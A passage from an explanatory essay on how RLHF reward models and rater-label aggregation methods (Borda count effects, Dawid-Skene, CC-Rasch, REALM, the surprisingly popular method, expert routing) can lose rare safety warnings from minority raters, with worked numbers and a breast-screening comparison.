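With the gap of ln 4, training multiplies the odds by 4^(1/β). The last column below assumes the chatbot was equally likely to give either reply before training.

| β | Odds of A over B multiplied by | Chance of B after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 5.9% |
| 0.2 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1,048,576 | about one in a million |

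The reward model is the same in every row. At β = 1 the chatbot gives the two replies in the proportions in which raters chose them, while at β = 0.1 it almost never gives the one that a fifth of raters considered safer. These figures describe the end point of perfect training, and real training usually stops earlier. The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the scores.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse. If 51 percent of raters prefer one reply and 49 percent the other, a chatbot that maximises reward with no penalty will always give the first. The penalty reduces this effect but adds another bias, because the answer then depends on the starting chatbot. If that chatbot already gave A nine times as often as B, the odds at β = 1 become 36 to 1 and B's chance falls to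 2.7 percent. Xiao and colleagues stress that this happens even when the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly, so collecting better preference data would not fix it. Stopping training early reduces the effect but does not remove it, since training still moves towards the same biased target.

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the best possible chatbot gives replies in the proportions that the reward model implies. In tests on two small models, a version of this method reduced the mismatch between chatbot and reward model by 41 percent for OPT-1.3B and 29 percent for Llama-2-7B. Matching the proportions makes sense for a question such as whether to suggest coffee or tea, but for the decongestant question it would give four users in five the dangerous reassurance.

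Collapse can also improve safety. If 80 percent of raters see the harm and prefer B, the same arithmetic at β = 0.1 gives the harmful reply a probability of about one in a million. Strong optimisation amplifies the preference for whichever reply scores higher, so it matters a great deal which one ranks first.

### Which reply ranks first?

With only two replies, a Bradley-Terry reward model gives the higher score to the one most raters prefer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that with more than two, the model follows a different voting rule and ranks replies by their Borda count, which is a reply's average chance of winning when a random rater compares it with a random alternative. The theorem applies to data with hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model never receives, such as who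 the rater is or what the rater knows.

The idea of the proof is short. At the lowest point of the loss, a small change in any reply's score makes no difference. Setting the slope to zero for reply A gives

sum over all other replies C of σ(r_A − r_C) = sum over all other replies C of P(A beats C)

The right side is A's Borda count, up to a constant factor. The left side is the number of wins that A's score predicts, which rises with the score. The same holds for every reply, so a higher Borda count means a higher score. According to Halpern and colleagues, the underlying identity goes back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

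The theorem assumes unlimited data, a separate score for every reply, and pairs drawn uniformly, so that every two replies are compared equally often. Under those conditions, Borda count can give a minority more influence than majority rule does. Suppose a question has six replies. A is appealing but harmful, B is good and safe, and the other four are poor. Eighty percent of raters put A first and B second. The remaining 20 percent see the harm, so they put B first and A last.

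A beats each of its five rivals 80 percent of the time, so its average is 0.80. B beats A only 20 percent of the time but always beats the four poor replies, so its average is (0.2 + 4)/5 = 0.84. B therefore gets the highest score, even though 80 percent of raters prefer A to B. If the developer first took a majority vote on each pair, A would win all five of its contests and rank first. Halpern and colleagues explain that this step turns the fit into another voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win.

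The minority's success in this example would be undone by adding a near-copy of A that raters like exactly as much as the original. The averages would become 0.75 for A and 0.73 for B, so the harmful reply would rank first again even though nobody's opinion had changed. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity a particular problem for language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer. The developer can fix it by giving less weight to replies that have many others close to them, but then has to decide when two replies count as close.

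Borda count also gives raters a reason to exaggerate. People who want B to win can help it by ranking A last, below replies they consider worse. This tactic has the same effect on the fit as a sincere warning.

Real reward models depart from the theorem because they compute every score from a shared set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Luise Ge and colleagues showing that such a model can rank one reply above another even when every rater prefers the second. Training fits the parameters to all comparisons at once, so it favours features that matter in many of them. A feature that signals a rare harm has little influence on the total loss, so the model could get those comparisons wrong even if every rater saw the danger.

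Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when the hidden context is the instruction that raters followed. They trained reward models on a public Anthropic dataset whose labels mark either the more helpful reply or the more harmless one. They then evaluated the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Each prompt came with one safe reply and one harmful one.

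| Labels used in training | Harmful reply scored higher |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% |
| Both | 25.1% |

Half of the labels in the mixed data concerned harm, and the model still scored the harmful reply higher in a quarter of the tests. But the researchers had to create some of the conflict between the two labeling standards. In the original dataset, the prompts in the harmlessness half were mostly attempts to provoke harm, so a reward model could infer from the prompt which standard to apply. To hide that clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite standard. The need for this step suggests that a reward model can keep a warning when the text shows where it applies.

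### What happens to the severity of a harm?

A comparison records which reply a rater preferred but not by how much. Suppose reply A benefits 80 percent of people by 1 point and harms the other 20 percent by 10 points, while reply B has no effect on anyone. The mean value of A is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so B is better on average. If people choose whichever reply is better for them, A still wins 80 percent of the votes and ranks first with the same gap of ln 4. The gap would still be ln 4 if the harm were 1 point or 1,000.

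Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more concrete example. A company asks its users whether a college admissions chatbot should mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. The majority avoid a small inconvenience, but some of the minority never learn how they could pay for college.

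Borda count has this effect because it replaces how much each person values a reply with the reply's percentile in that person's ranking. A reply that someone ranks last gets the same percentile whether it is slightly worse than the others or could kill them. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can also be an advantage, because a system that gave full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. For example, a rater who hates every joke about their football team should not outweigh everyone else.

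Because people's choices are noisy, votes carry a little information about the severity of a harm. If each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, someone who gains 1 point from A chooses it only 73 percent of the time, while someone who would lose a lot almost never does. In the example, A then wins 64 percent of the votes if the harm is 1 point, 59 percent if it is 3 points, and 58 percent if it is 10. Increasing the harm from 3 points to 10 lowers the mean value of A from +0.2 to −1.2, but lowers its vote share by only about 1 percentage point. Once a harm is bad enough that its victims always vote against A, making it worse doesn't change the vote.

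A cleverer way of fitting the scores can't solve this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove it with two imaginary populations, in which everyone values reply A at 0:

| | Half of people value B at | The other half value B at | Mean value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Second population | +1 | −3 | −1 |

Half of the people in each population prefer B, so even unlimited comparisons would look the same for both. Any method must therefore give both populations the same ranking and be wrong about at least one. Halpern and colleagues note that the problem remains when choices are noisy, unless the chance of choosing a reply rises linearly with its advantage. The Bradley-Terry curve flattens at both ends, so the problem remains for Bradley-Terry models.

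The Bradley-Terry ranking agrees with the ranking by mean value if people's individual deviations from the mean are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply, with some mild conditions on its shape. Ordinary differences in taste may come close to meeting this assumption. A harm that only specialists notice violates it badly, because specialists' judgments differ from everyone else's on the harmful reply but hardly at all on the others.

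Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count can also overrule a majority, even when the mean agrees with that majority. In their example, one reply is worth 10 points to 60 percent of people and nothing to the rest. A majority prefers it to each of the two alternatives, and it has by far the highest mean value, but a blander reply gets a higher Borda count because almost everyone prefers that reply to the third option. Researchers have responded with reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each reply, and with max-min training, which tries to improve the result for the worst-off group.

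### How much value can a method lose?

If comparisons can't reveal mean value exactly, they might still be good enough to find a reply that is nearly the best. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a method can fall short. They define its distortion as the largest value, over all possible populations, of

best achievable average utility / average utility that the method achieves

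A distortion of 1 would be perfect. Each person's utility for a reply lies between 0 and 1, and people choose according to their own Bradley-Terry models. The parameter η measures how closely their choices follow their utilities. At η = 10, a person who values one reply 0.1 above another picks it 73 percent of the time, and a person who values it 1 above the other almost always picks it.

When each person supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about η/2. At η = 10 that is 5, so for some population even the best method achieves no more than about a fifth of the highest possible average. If nothing limits how far training can move the chatbot, the distortion of RLHF is at least about η for large η, and at most of the order of η². With a limit on movement, it can grow exponentially with η. It has no upper bound if the developer draws correlated replies for each comparison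 instead of independent ones. The same results apply to direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model.

A different method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the minimum of about η/2 in both settings. Without using scores, it looks for a chatbot whose replies would win at least half the time against any rival's. This is a better guarantee for the average person, but it doesn't help the 20 percent in the two-reply example. A beats B by majority, so with no limit on movement the method always gives A. It would also give A in the six-reply example, where Borda count picked the minority's preferred reply.

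These are all worst cases over hypothetical populations, and they don't measure how much RLHF loses with actual raters. Haghtalab has since co-written a sequel, cited by Halpern and colleagues and subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, so assessments of RLHF are still changing. Distortion is also a single figure for the whole population, while *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines how the loss arises for each participant and group, which is closer to what someone would need to know about an ignored warning.

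### What a second comparison adds

One comparison per rater can't distinguish steady disagreement from carelessness. Suppose 20 percent of votes go to B, the safer reply. Every rater might pick B a fifth of the time by accident, or a fixed fifth of raters might see a harm and always pick B. If each rater judges two pairs that raise the same issue, only 4 percent of raters will choose the safer reply both times under the first explanation, compared with 20 percent under the second.

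Halpern and colleagues describe two 2026 papers that prove theorems based on this idea, one by Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues and the other by Ge and colleagues. Both assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of a reply. If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can tell a population that is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. A developer with enough data can recover the whole distribution of rater types if each rater makes two comparisons and some further mild conditions hold. Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for raters who pick the best of three replies.

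A developer who knows the distribution can aim for something other than the highest mean. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply worth 2 to everyone with a reply worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the other half. Both have a mean of 2, but Nash welfare, which multiplies the utilities, favours the first reply (2 × 2 = 4 against 3 × 1 = 3). A criterion like this gives more weight to people whom a reply would leave badly off.

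These theorems describe simplified raters and very large datasets. They also require the developer to know which comparisons came from the same person, and public datasets often don't include that information.

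## Can weighting raters or lowering the threshold recover minority flags?

The simplest change a developer can make is to require fewer flags. In the example pool, a fifth of raters are specialists. Suppose that every rater wrongly flags 5 percent of safe replies and that 5 percent of replies are harmful. A majority vote of three raters catches 16.8 percent of the harmful replies. If one flag is enough, the same three raters catch 59.5 percent, because a harmful reply gets through only when all three pass it, each with probability 0.74 (0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 = 0.405).

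Lowering the threshold to one flag also raises the false-alarm rate from 0.7 to 14.3 percent. Safe replies are 19 times as common as harmful ones here, so most flagged replies are safe. Out of 1,000 replies, the one-flag rule catches 30 of the 50 harmful ones instead of 8, but it flags about 135 safe ones instead of 7.

| Rule | Harmful replies caught | Safe replies flagged | Share of flagged replies that are harmful |
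|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 16.8% | 0.7% | 55% |
| Any of three | 59.5% | 14.3% | 18% |
| Any of 21 | 99.8% | 65.9% | 7% |
| At least four of 21 | 83.5% | 1.9% | 70% |

Larger panels made majority vote worse, but they are useful with a suitable threshold. With 21 raters, an average of 26 percent flag a harmful reply and 5 percent flag a safe one, so a threshold of four flags separates the two fairly well. The one-flag rule fails at this size because two in three safe replies will get at least one flag.

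The best cut-off depends on how many raters recognise the harm. If specialists made up 2 percent of the pool instead of 20, the four-flag rule would catch only 22 percent of harmful replies. The figures also assume that raters' false alarms are independent. If many raters object to any mention of bombs, a harmless answer about the Second World War could easily collect four flags.

*What is the ground truth?* (2021) compared accepting a label from a single rater with requiring a majority vote, using real labels for sound recordings. The rarest label, "announcement jingle", applied to 116 recordings under the single-rater rule and 8 under majority vote, a loss of 93 percent. The most common label, "adults talking", fell by only 24 percent, from 3,168 recordings to 2,401. A majority threshold can therefore remove a much larger share of a rare label than of a common one, though these counts don't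 show how many of the lost labels were correct.

### How much worse is a miss than a false alarm?

A developer can work out the right threshold from the costs of the two mistakes. Let p be the probability that a reply is harmful, given the votes. Passing the reply has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

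If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which is what overall accuracy implies. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9 percent.

In the example pool, a reply with exactly one flag from three raters has a 14 percent chance of being harmful, so accepting lone flags is worthwhile if a miss is more than about six times worse than a false alarm. That seems easily true of advice that could kill someone but unlikely for a mildly rude joke, so the developer can use different thresholds for different kinds of harm. How bad a false alarm is also depends on what happens to flagged replies. Sending a reply to a second reviewer is less harmful than deleting it or training a chatbot to refuse, which can hurt people who needed the answer.

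A one-flag rule is easy to abuse because it lets any rater on a panel mark a reply as harmful. Suppose a project draws panels of three at random from 100 raters, and five of them flag everything, either from carelessness or because they want to block a topic. About 14 percent of panels will include at least one of the five, and every reply those panels see will count as harmful. Under majority vote, one such rater could not decide the result alone. Requiring a written reason and checking a sample of each rater's lone flags both make abuse harder. Removing frequent dissenters would remove specialists along with the raters who flag everything.

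### How does Dawid-Skene weight raters?

A threshold treats every flag alike, but a flag can mean very different things depending on who raised it. The best-known method for using this information, when the developer has it, is Dawid-Skene, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It is the older method that beat majority vote on the bird images described earlier.

Dawid-Skene gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label to items of each true class. For safety labels, the table needs only two numbers, the rater's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. The difficulty is that estimating them requires the true labels, which nobody has. The method gets round this with expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between two estimates:

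1. Start with a rough guess at each item's label, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate each rater's confusion matrix, along with the share of items that are harmful.
3. Use those matrices to recalculate the probability that each item is harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting each item as partly harmful and partly safe according to its probability, until the numbers stop changing.

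Step 3 uses Bayes' theorem. Each vote multiplies the odds of harm by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of that vote on a harmful reply divided by its chance on a safe one:

odds of harm after the votes = odds before × product of the likelihood ratios

Suppose that a specialist flags a reply and four other raters pass it. The specialist flags 90 percent of harmful replies and 5 percent of safe ones, so the flag has a ratio of 0.90/0.05 = 18. The others pass 90 percent of harmful replies and 95 percent of safe ones, so each pass has a ratio of 0.90/0.95 = 0.947. These passes are weak evidence, because the four would probably have passed the reply even if it were harmful. With 5 percent of replies harmful, the odds start at 1 to 19, and

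(1/19) × 18 × 0.947⁴ = 0.76

Odds of 0.76 mean a probability of 43 percent. Flagging the reply is then right if a miss is more than 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Who flagged, on a panel of five | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| The specialist, and four others passed | 43% |
| Unknown, with raters drawn at random from the pool | 9% |
| A non-specialist, and four other non-specialists passed | 8% |
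| A non-specialist, and the specialist and three others passed | 1% |

Majority vote gives all four replies the same label. With good estimates of how reliable each rater is, a developer could take the first reply seriously without letting a single flag from any rater decide the label.

### Is one reliability score per rater enough?

Many methods simplify matters by giving each rater a single score. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that if votes are independent and a rater is equally accurate whichever answer is correct, the best weight for choosing between two answers is

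weight = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

Raters with equal accuracy should therefore get equal weights, and the method becomes majority vote.

When harms are rare, this score obscures how much better specialists are at recognizing them, because nearly everyone is right about the many safe replies. In the example pool, specialists are right on 94.75 percent of all replies and other raters on 90.75 percent, giving them weights of 2.9 and 2.3. On a panel of three, two non-specialists have a combined weight of 4.6 and outvote the specialist, so the weighted vote always matches the majority.

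GLAD, published in 2009 by Jacob Whitehill and colleagues, adds the idea that some items are harder than others. The chance that a rater labels an item correctly is

σ(rater's ability × item's easiness)

where σ is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. Singer and colleagues point out that this formula contains nothing about the item's true class. A rater's chance of recognising a harmful item must therefore equal their chance of recognising an equally easy safe one. But specialists differ from other raters only on harmful replies, and GLAD cannot represent a difference on one class alone. If it used the overall accuracies above, and all items were equally easy, it would treat each of the four passes as strong evidence of safety. The reply with a 43 percent chance of harm would then get a probability of about one in 10,000.

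Singer and colleagues designed CC-Rasch to fix this. It gives each rater a separate ability for each class, and each item a separate difficulty:

chance that rater r correctly labels item i of class k = σ(ability of r on k − difficulty of i for k)

A specialist could have an ability of 2.2 on harm and the other raters −2.2, which means that on an item of difficulty zero the specialist catches harm 90 percent of the time and the others 10 percent. All of them could have the same ability on safe replies. The method estimates these numbers by expectation-maximisation, without gold labels, and pulls extreme estimates towards the average so that a rater isn't treated as an expert because of a few lucky votes.

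The researchers tested CC-Rasch on 33 datasets, measuring how much of the least common class each method recovered. It beat Dawid-Skene on 21, tied on 5 and did worse on 7. They report averages for 16 binary datasets, where CC-Rasch recovered 85.9 percent, compared with 81.1 for Dawid-Skene, 73.2 for majority vote and 72.0 for GLAD. PLAT, a 2015 method that adjusts the vote threshold without scoring individual raters, also recovered 85.9 percent.

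Recovering the extra flags also produces false alarms. The table covers two of the datasets: a product-classification dataset with three raters per item, and the Jigsaw toxic comments described earlier. The false-alarm rates follow from the published F1 scores, which reflect both missed flags and false alarms.

| Method | Products: rarer class caught | Products: false alarms | Jigsaw: toxic comments caught | Jigsaw: false alarms |
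|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 61% | 6% | 92% | under 1% |
| GLAD | 52% | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| Dawid-Skene | 64% | 2% | 97% | under 1% |
| CC-Rasch | 83% | 18% | 96% | 4% |
| PLAT | 89% | 39% | 100% | 21% |

CC-Rasch does better on the product data partly because it assigns the rare class more readily. Lowering Dawid-Skene's probability threshold might also catch more rare-class items, but the comparison doesn't test this. On Jigsaw, the only toxicity dataset in the benchmark, Dawid-Skene caught slightly more of the toxic comments than CC-Rasch with fewer false alarms, so the case for using CC-Rasch on safety labels is still weak.

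Even a separate estimate of each rater's ability to recognise harm may be too coarse, since a pharmacist may recognise dangerous drug advice but miss coded insults. A developer could fit the model separately to each category of harm, but would then have fewer labels for each estimate.

### Learning reliability while training the model

The methods so far combine the labels first and train a model on the result. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate the raters' reliability during training instead. Their method treats each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

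chance of the observed label = e × model's probability for that label + (1 − e) / number of possible labels

Here e is the rater's expertise, a number between 0 and 1 that training adjusts along with the model. It rises when the model can predict the rater's labels from the text, which gives those labels more influence, and falls when the labels look random. Unlike a vote, this method works even when each item has only one rater, as long as the data identify that rater.

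On Wikipedia comments labeled as personal attacks or not, a small model trained this way was right 93.5 percent of the time, compared with 91.6 percent using Dawid-Skene labels and 84.9 percent using majority labels. These overall accuracy figures don't show whether REALM caught more of the attacks. The researchers had built the rater pool from the 150 people who agreed most with the gold labels and the 150 who agreed least, so the gain would probably be smaller with an ordinary pool. On emotion labels from trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference.

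Ghiasvand and colleagues warn that the method estimates expertise poorly when there are only two possible labels, as there usually are for safety. On a set of two-choice questions with simulated raters, it estimated the expertise of a rater who was right 90 percent of the time at only 0.28. When they added more unreliable raters, so that this rater was one of ten instead of one of three, the trained model's accuracy fell from 65 to 44 percent. The method still did well on two sets of real binary labels.

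Like GLAD, REALM gives each rater a single score within a task, which creates the same problem. It models a poor rater as someone who guesses at random, but the non-specialists in the example pool pass almost everything, so they would look quite reliable. If the model being trained hasn't learned that two drugs interact, it can't predict the pharmacist's flags, and those flags may look like guesses. This last problem should shrink as models learn more medicine.

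### Can these methods punish the raters who see more?

The main objection to learned weights is that, without gold labels, a rater's reliability has to be estimated from some kind of agreement. A specialist who notices what the other raters miss will often disagree with them, and may therefore get a low weight.

Suppose one specialist and four non-specialists rate every reply, and Dawid-Skene starts from the majority vote. Few harmful replies get the three flags needed for a majority, so most of the specialist's correct flags initially count as false alarms. The method therefore estimates the specialist's false-alarm rate at 9 percent when it is actually 5. After this first round, it gives the specialist's flag slightly less weight than a non-specialist's, multiplying the odds of harm by about 10 for the specialist and about 11 for a non-specialist. The true ratios are 18 and 2.

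Later rounds can correct this only if the votes contain evidence that the specialist is right, which comes from raters flagging the same replies. In 1,000 replies, two specialists would both flag about 43, compared with 9 if their flags were unrelated. A specialist and a non-specialist would both flag about 7, compared with 5 if unrelated. With only one specialist on each panel, the votes look much as they would if that person were just quicker to object.

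The risk is therefore greatest when each item has few raters. The CC-Rasch benchmark has only two binary datasets with fewer than five ratings per item, and on those Dawid-Skene recovered 68.1 percent of the rarer class, while majority vote recovered 68.6 percent. A developer can reduce the risk by having two people with the same expertise rate some of the same items.

Shared blind spots create a different problem because methods such as Dawid-Skene assume that raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes. If four raters miss a harm for the same reason, the method counts their votes as four separate pieces of evidence that the reply is safe, and their agreement also makes all four look more reliable. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found a small effect of this kind with language models as raters. On a test of whether one sentence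 follows from another, majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time and Dawid-Skene 70.7 percent, but on another reasoning test Dawid-Skene did slightly better than the vote.

Ghiasvand and colleagues produced a much larger failure in a simulation with four-option questions, where one rater was right 90 percent of the time and two were right 10 percent of the time. A model trained on Dawid-Skene labels scored 19 percent, compared with 43 percent for majority vote and 57 percent for REALM. The test is harsh because two of the raters did worse than random guessing, which would be right 25 percent of the time, but it shows how badly Dawid-Skene can fail when it gives the wrong raters more weight.

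Some newer methods don't assume that raters err independently. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models which raters tend to err together, so that a group of near-identical votes need not count as several independent ones. This should give a lone dissenter more influence, but knowing which raters vote alike can't establish whether the dissenter is right.

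Even a perfectly fitted Dawid-Skene model is unsuitable when raters disagree about values. Davani and colleagues object that it and related models still reduce the votes to one "correct" label. A rater who finds an image degrading may get a low reliability score just for belonging to a small group.

### Do known answers solve the problem?

A developer can avoid relying on agreement among raters by mixing in items with known gold labels. *CrowdAgent* (2025), a system for managing human and machine labels, can use such items instead of a vote to set the starting confusion matrices.

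A developer can identify specialists with very few items if it chooses them well. A specialist from the example pool would catch at least six of ten replies with a known harm 99.8 percent of the time, while a non-specialist would do so about once in 7,000 tries. The ten replies have to be harmful, because a random sample of 100 would contain only about five harmful ones, and scoring raters on their overall accuracy would again hide the specialists.

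Singer and colleagues gave gold labels for a random share of the items to two methods, Dawid-Skene and a vote that weighted raters by their performance on those items. CC-Rasch got no gold labels. With balanced classes, the weighted vote did as well as CC-Rasch or better. Surprisingly, both gold-based methods fell further behind CC-Rasch as the classes became less balanced. Singer and colleagues attributed this to CC-Rasch's treatment of item difficulty, but a random sample would also have contained few examples of the rare class, which may help explain the result.

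Testing raters on items with known answers can only identify specialists in harms the developer already knows about. It also measures agreement with the experts who set the gold labels, so a rater who recognises a coded insult that those experts missed will lose weight for being right. The gain from weighting can also be small. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, weights based on measured accuracy raised the result on the sentence test only from 72.0 to 72.2 percent.

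### Can raters' predictions about each other help?

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a method in which each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more common than people predicted. It needs no gold labels or record of past work.

Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, famous city there, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be outnumbered. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore very high, and the actual share falls short of it, so "no" wins. Weighting the votes by confidence would not have helped because both sides were about equally sure.

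The pharmacist similarly knows both that the drug combination is dangerous and that most people have never heard of it. Suppose that raters in the example pool know how often people flag harmful and safe replies in general. For a harmful reply, they should predict on average that 7 percent of the pool will flag it. But 26 percent will, so "harmful" is surprisingly popular. For a safe reply, they should predict 6 percent, but only 5 percent will flag it, so "safe" is surprisingly popular.

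Prelec and colleagues prove that the method finds the best answer available from the evidence, given unlimited respondents who reason perfectly. Across 490 real questions, it made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority vote. In one study that resembles the problem of rare harms, art professionals judged whether works were worth more than $30,000, and most leaned towards "no" because expensive works are rare. One professional had about a 30 percent chance of judging a $100,000 work correctly, while a majority vote of the panel had only a 10 percent chance. The method lowered the share of votes needed for "expensive" from 50 percent to about 25 percent. It also did better than majority vote when 25 dermatologists judged whether photographs of skin lesions showed cancer.

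The method fails on small panels. If one of three raters flags a reply, the share of flags is 33 percent, far above a predicted 7 percent. Any flag would therefore be surprisingly popular, so the method would be equivalent to the one-flag rule, with its 14.3 percent false-alarm rate. On a panel of 21, two flags would be enough, and the false-alarm rate would be 28 percent. The proof doesn't cover these panels because it assumes unlimited respondents.

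Tests on forecasts have been less encouraging. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, had students predict American football games. The method was right 51.4 percent of the time, compared with 53.9 percent for majority vote. Among students who had scored well on a football quiz, it did slightly better than the vote (60.2 against 59.0 percent). For US elections, it did a little better than the vote among people who had passed a knowledge test, but worse among those who called themselves extremely knowledgeable (71.8 against 77.3 percent). The method may suit safety labels better than forecasts, because a pharmacist can know that two drugs interact, but nobody can know a game's result in advance. Still, the election result is a good reason to test raters' expertise instead of asking them about it.

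For language models, Ai and colleagues prove that the method gives the correct answer an average lead no larger than majority vote does. But their proof assumes that each rater's accuracy is the same for every answer, which rules out the pattern that makes rare harms difficult.

Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, also use people's predictions of what others will say to identify likely experts who have no track record. Their method beat existing methods on 500 two-option problems. A safety team could collect these predictions with one extra question per item, though this would slow the work, and raters could learn to game it. Someone who wants a reply blocked can flag it and predict that nobody else will, which makes the flag look more surprising. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying people partly for accurate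 predictions.

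## Does sending disputed items to experts work?

Routing sends selected items to new raters with the relevant expertise, whereas weights and thresholds make better use of votes a panel has already cast. A project can select items by topic before anyone rates them, by rater disagreement after a first round, or with a learned policy that picks a rater for each question.

With topic routing, a project team could send every reply that mentions a medicine to a pharmacist, much as STAR gave attacks on medical rules to medical professionals. The drug names are enough to select the decongestant answer, so nobody has to notice its danger first. But the team has to think of the topic in advance, and a coded insult may contain no word that a filter would catch.

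Disagreement routing saves expert time because ordinary raters label the items first. For *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a content moderation dataset, experts reviewed items whose provisional labels were conflicting or unstable. They also audited items that depended on subtle points of policy, where they could catch mistakes that nobody had disputed.

### What does it cost to wait for a flag?

In the example pool, each reply has three raters and 5 percent of replies are harmful. If one flag is enough to send a reply to an expert, experts review 165 of every 1,000 replies. These are 30 of the 50 harmful replies and 135 safe ones.

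Suppose the expert is as accurate as the specialists in the pool, who catch 90 percent of harmful replies and wrongly flag 5 percent of safe ones. Suppose also that the expert's mistakes are independent of those made by the first three raters.

| Method | Harmful replies caught | Safe replies flagged | Expert readings per 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 16.8% | 0.7% | 0 |
| Any flag from three | 59.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
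| Any flag, then an expert decides | 53.5% | 0.7% | 165 |
| Any flag, then an expert in the wrong field decides | 5.9% | 0.7% | 165 |
| An expert reads everything | 90% | 5% | 1,000 |

Sending disputed replies to experts catches about three times as many harmful replies as majority vote, with the same false-alarm rate, but only if each reply reaches the right expert. Someone who recognises the harm in question no better than the ordinary raters will dismiss nearly every correct flag, and the result is worse than a majority vote. The dissenter's written reason often shows which expertise a reply needs, which the split vote alone does not.

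Disagreement routing saves money only if an expert reading costs more than about 3.6 times as much as an ordinary one. Below that, it is cheaper to skip the first round and have one expert read everything. At ten times, routing is less than half the price of having an expert read everything.

No rater flagged the other 40.5 percent of harmful replies, so no expert sees them. With five raters instead of three, 78 percent of harmful replies would reach an expert, but so would enough safe replies that the experts would have to read a quarter of the data.

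Random audits can show how much harm is getting through. About 2.4 percent of the unflagged replies are harmful, so an audit of 5 percent of them, or 42 replies out of every 1,000 rated, would catch only about one harmful reply. But an audit of 1,000 unflagged replies would contain about 24, enough to show that the first round is missing harmful replies and perhaps what they have in common. If most concern medicines, the project can add a topic rule.

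### What happens in breast screening?

Breast screening has used a similar design for decades, and biopsies and later diagnoses help show who was right. In Norway's programme, two radiologists independently score each woman's mammograms from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either gives a score of 2 or higher, they discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they can't agree, they consult a third radiologist.

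Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, analysed results for 487,118 women. About 10 percent of the examinations went to discussion. The programme recalled 4.1 percent of the women and found cancer in 0.62 percent.

Of the 3,024 cancers found, 697 (23 percent) had been flagged by only one of the two radiologists. A rule requiring both flags would have missed them at that screening. These cancers tended to be smaller than those both radiologists flagged (median 11 versus 14 millimetres), so missing one might have mattered less on average.

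The discussion also dismissed some flags that may have been correct. Of the 27,008 women sent home after only one radiologist had flagged them, 340 were diagnosed with cancer by the next screening round. That is about half the number of cancers that the discussion confirmed from a single flag. Some of the 340 may have had no visible cancer at the time, or may have developed it somewhere other than the spot the radiologist flagged.

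In the whole study, 911 women were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, including 97 of those 340. Neither radiologist had flagged 735 of the 911 (81 percent). This looks like the ceiling in the example pool, except that many of these cancers were probably not visible yet, whereas a harmful reply is there in full when the raters read it. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which radiologists, looking back, could see only 20 to 25 percent of such cancers on the earlier images.

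*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) reports the effect of recalling a woman whenever either of two radiologists flags her. Among 99,013 screenings, adding the second radiologist's flags raised the recall rate from 3.0 to 3.6 percent and detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000. The second radiologist found 82 more cancers and raised 530 more false alarms. Arbitration can remove many such false alarms. At a UK unit reviewed in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024), 503 of the 815 women whose readers had disagreed were sent home after arbitration. The other 312 had further tests, which found 40 cancers.

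The screening evidence supports reviewing a flag raised by only one reader before discarding it. It applies less directly to a mixed pool of raters, because both readers in screening are radiologists, whereas four-fifths of the first readers in the example pool hardly recognise the harm.

### Learning whom to ask

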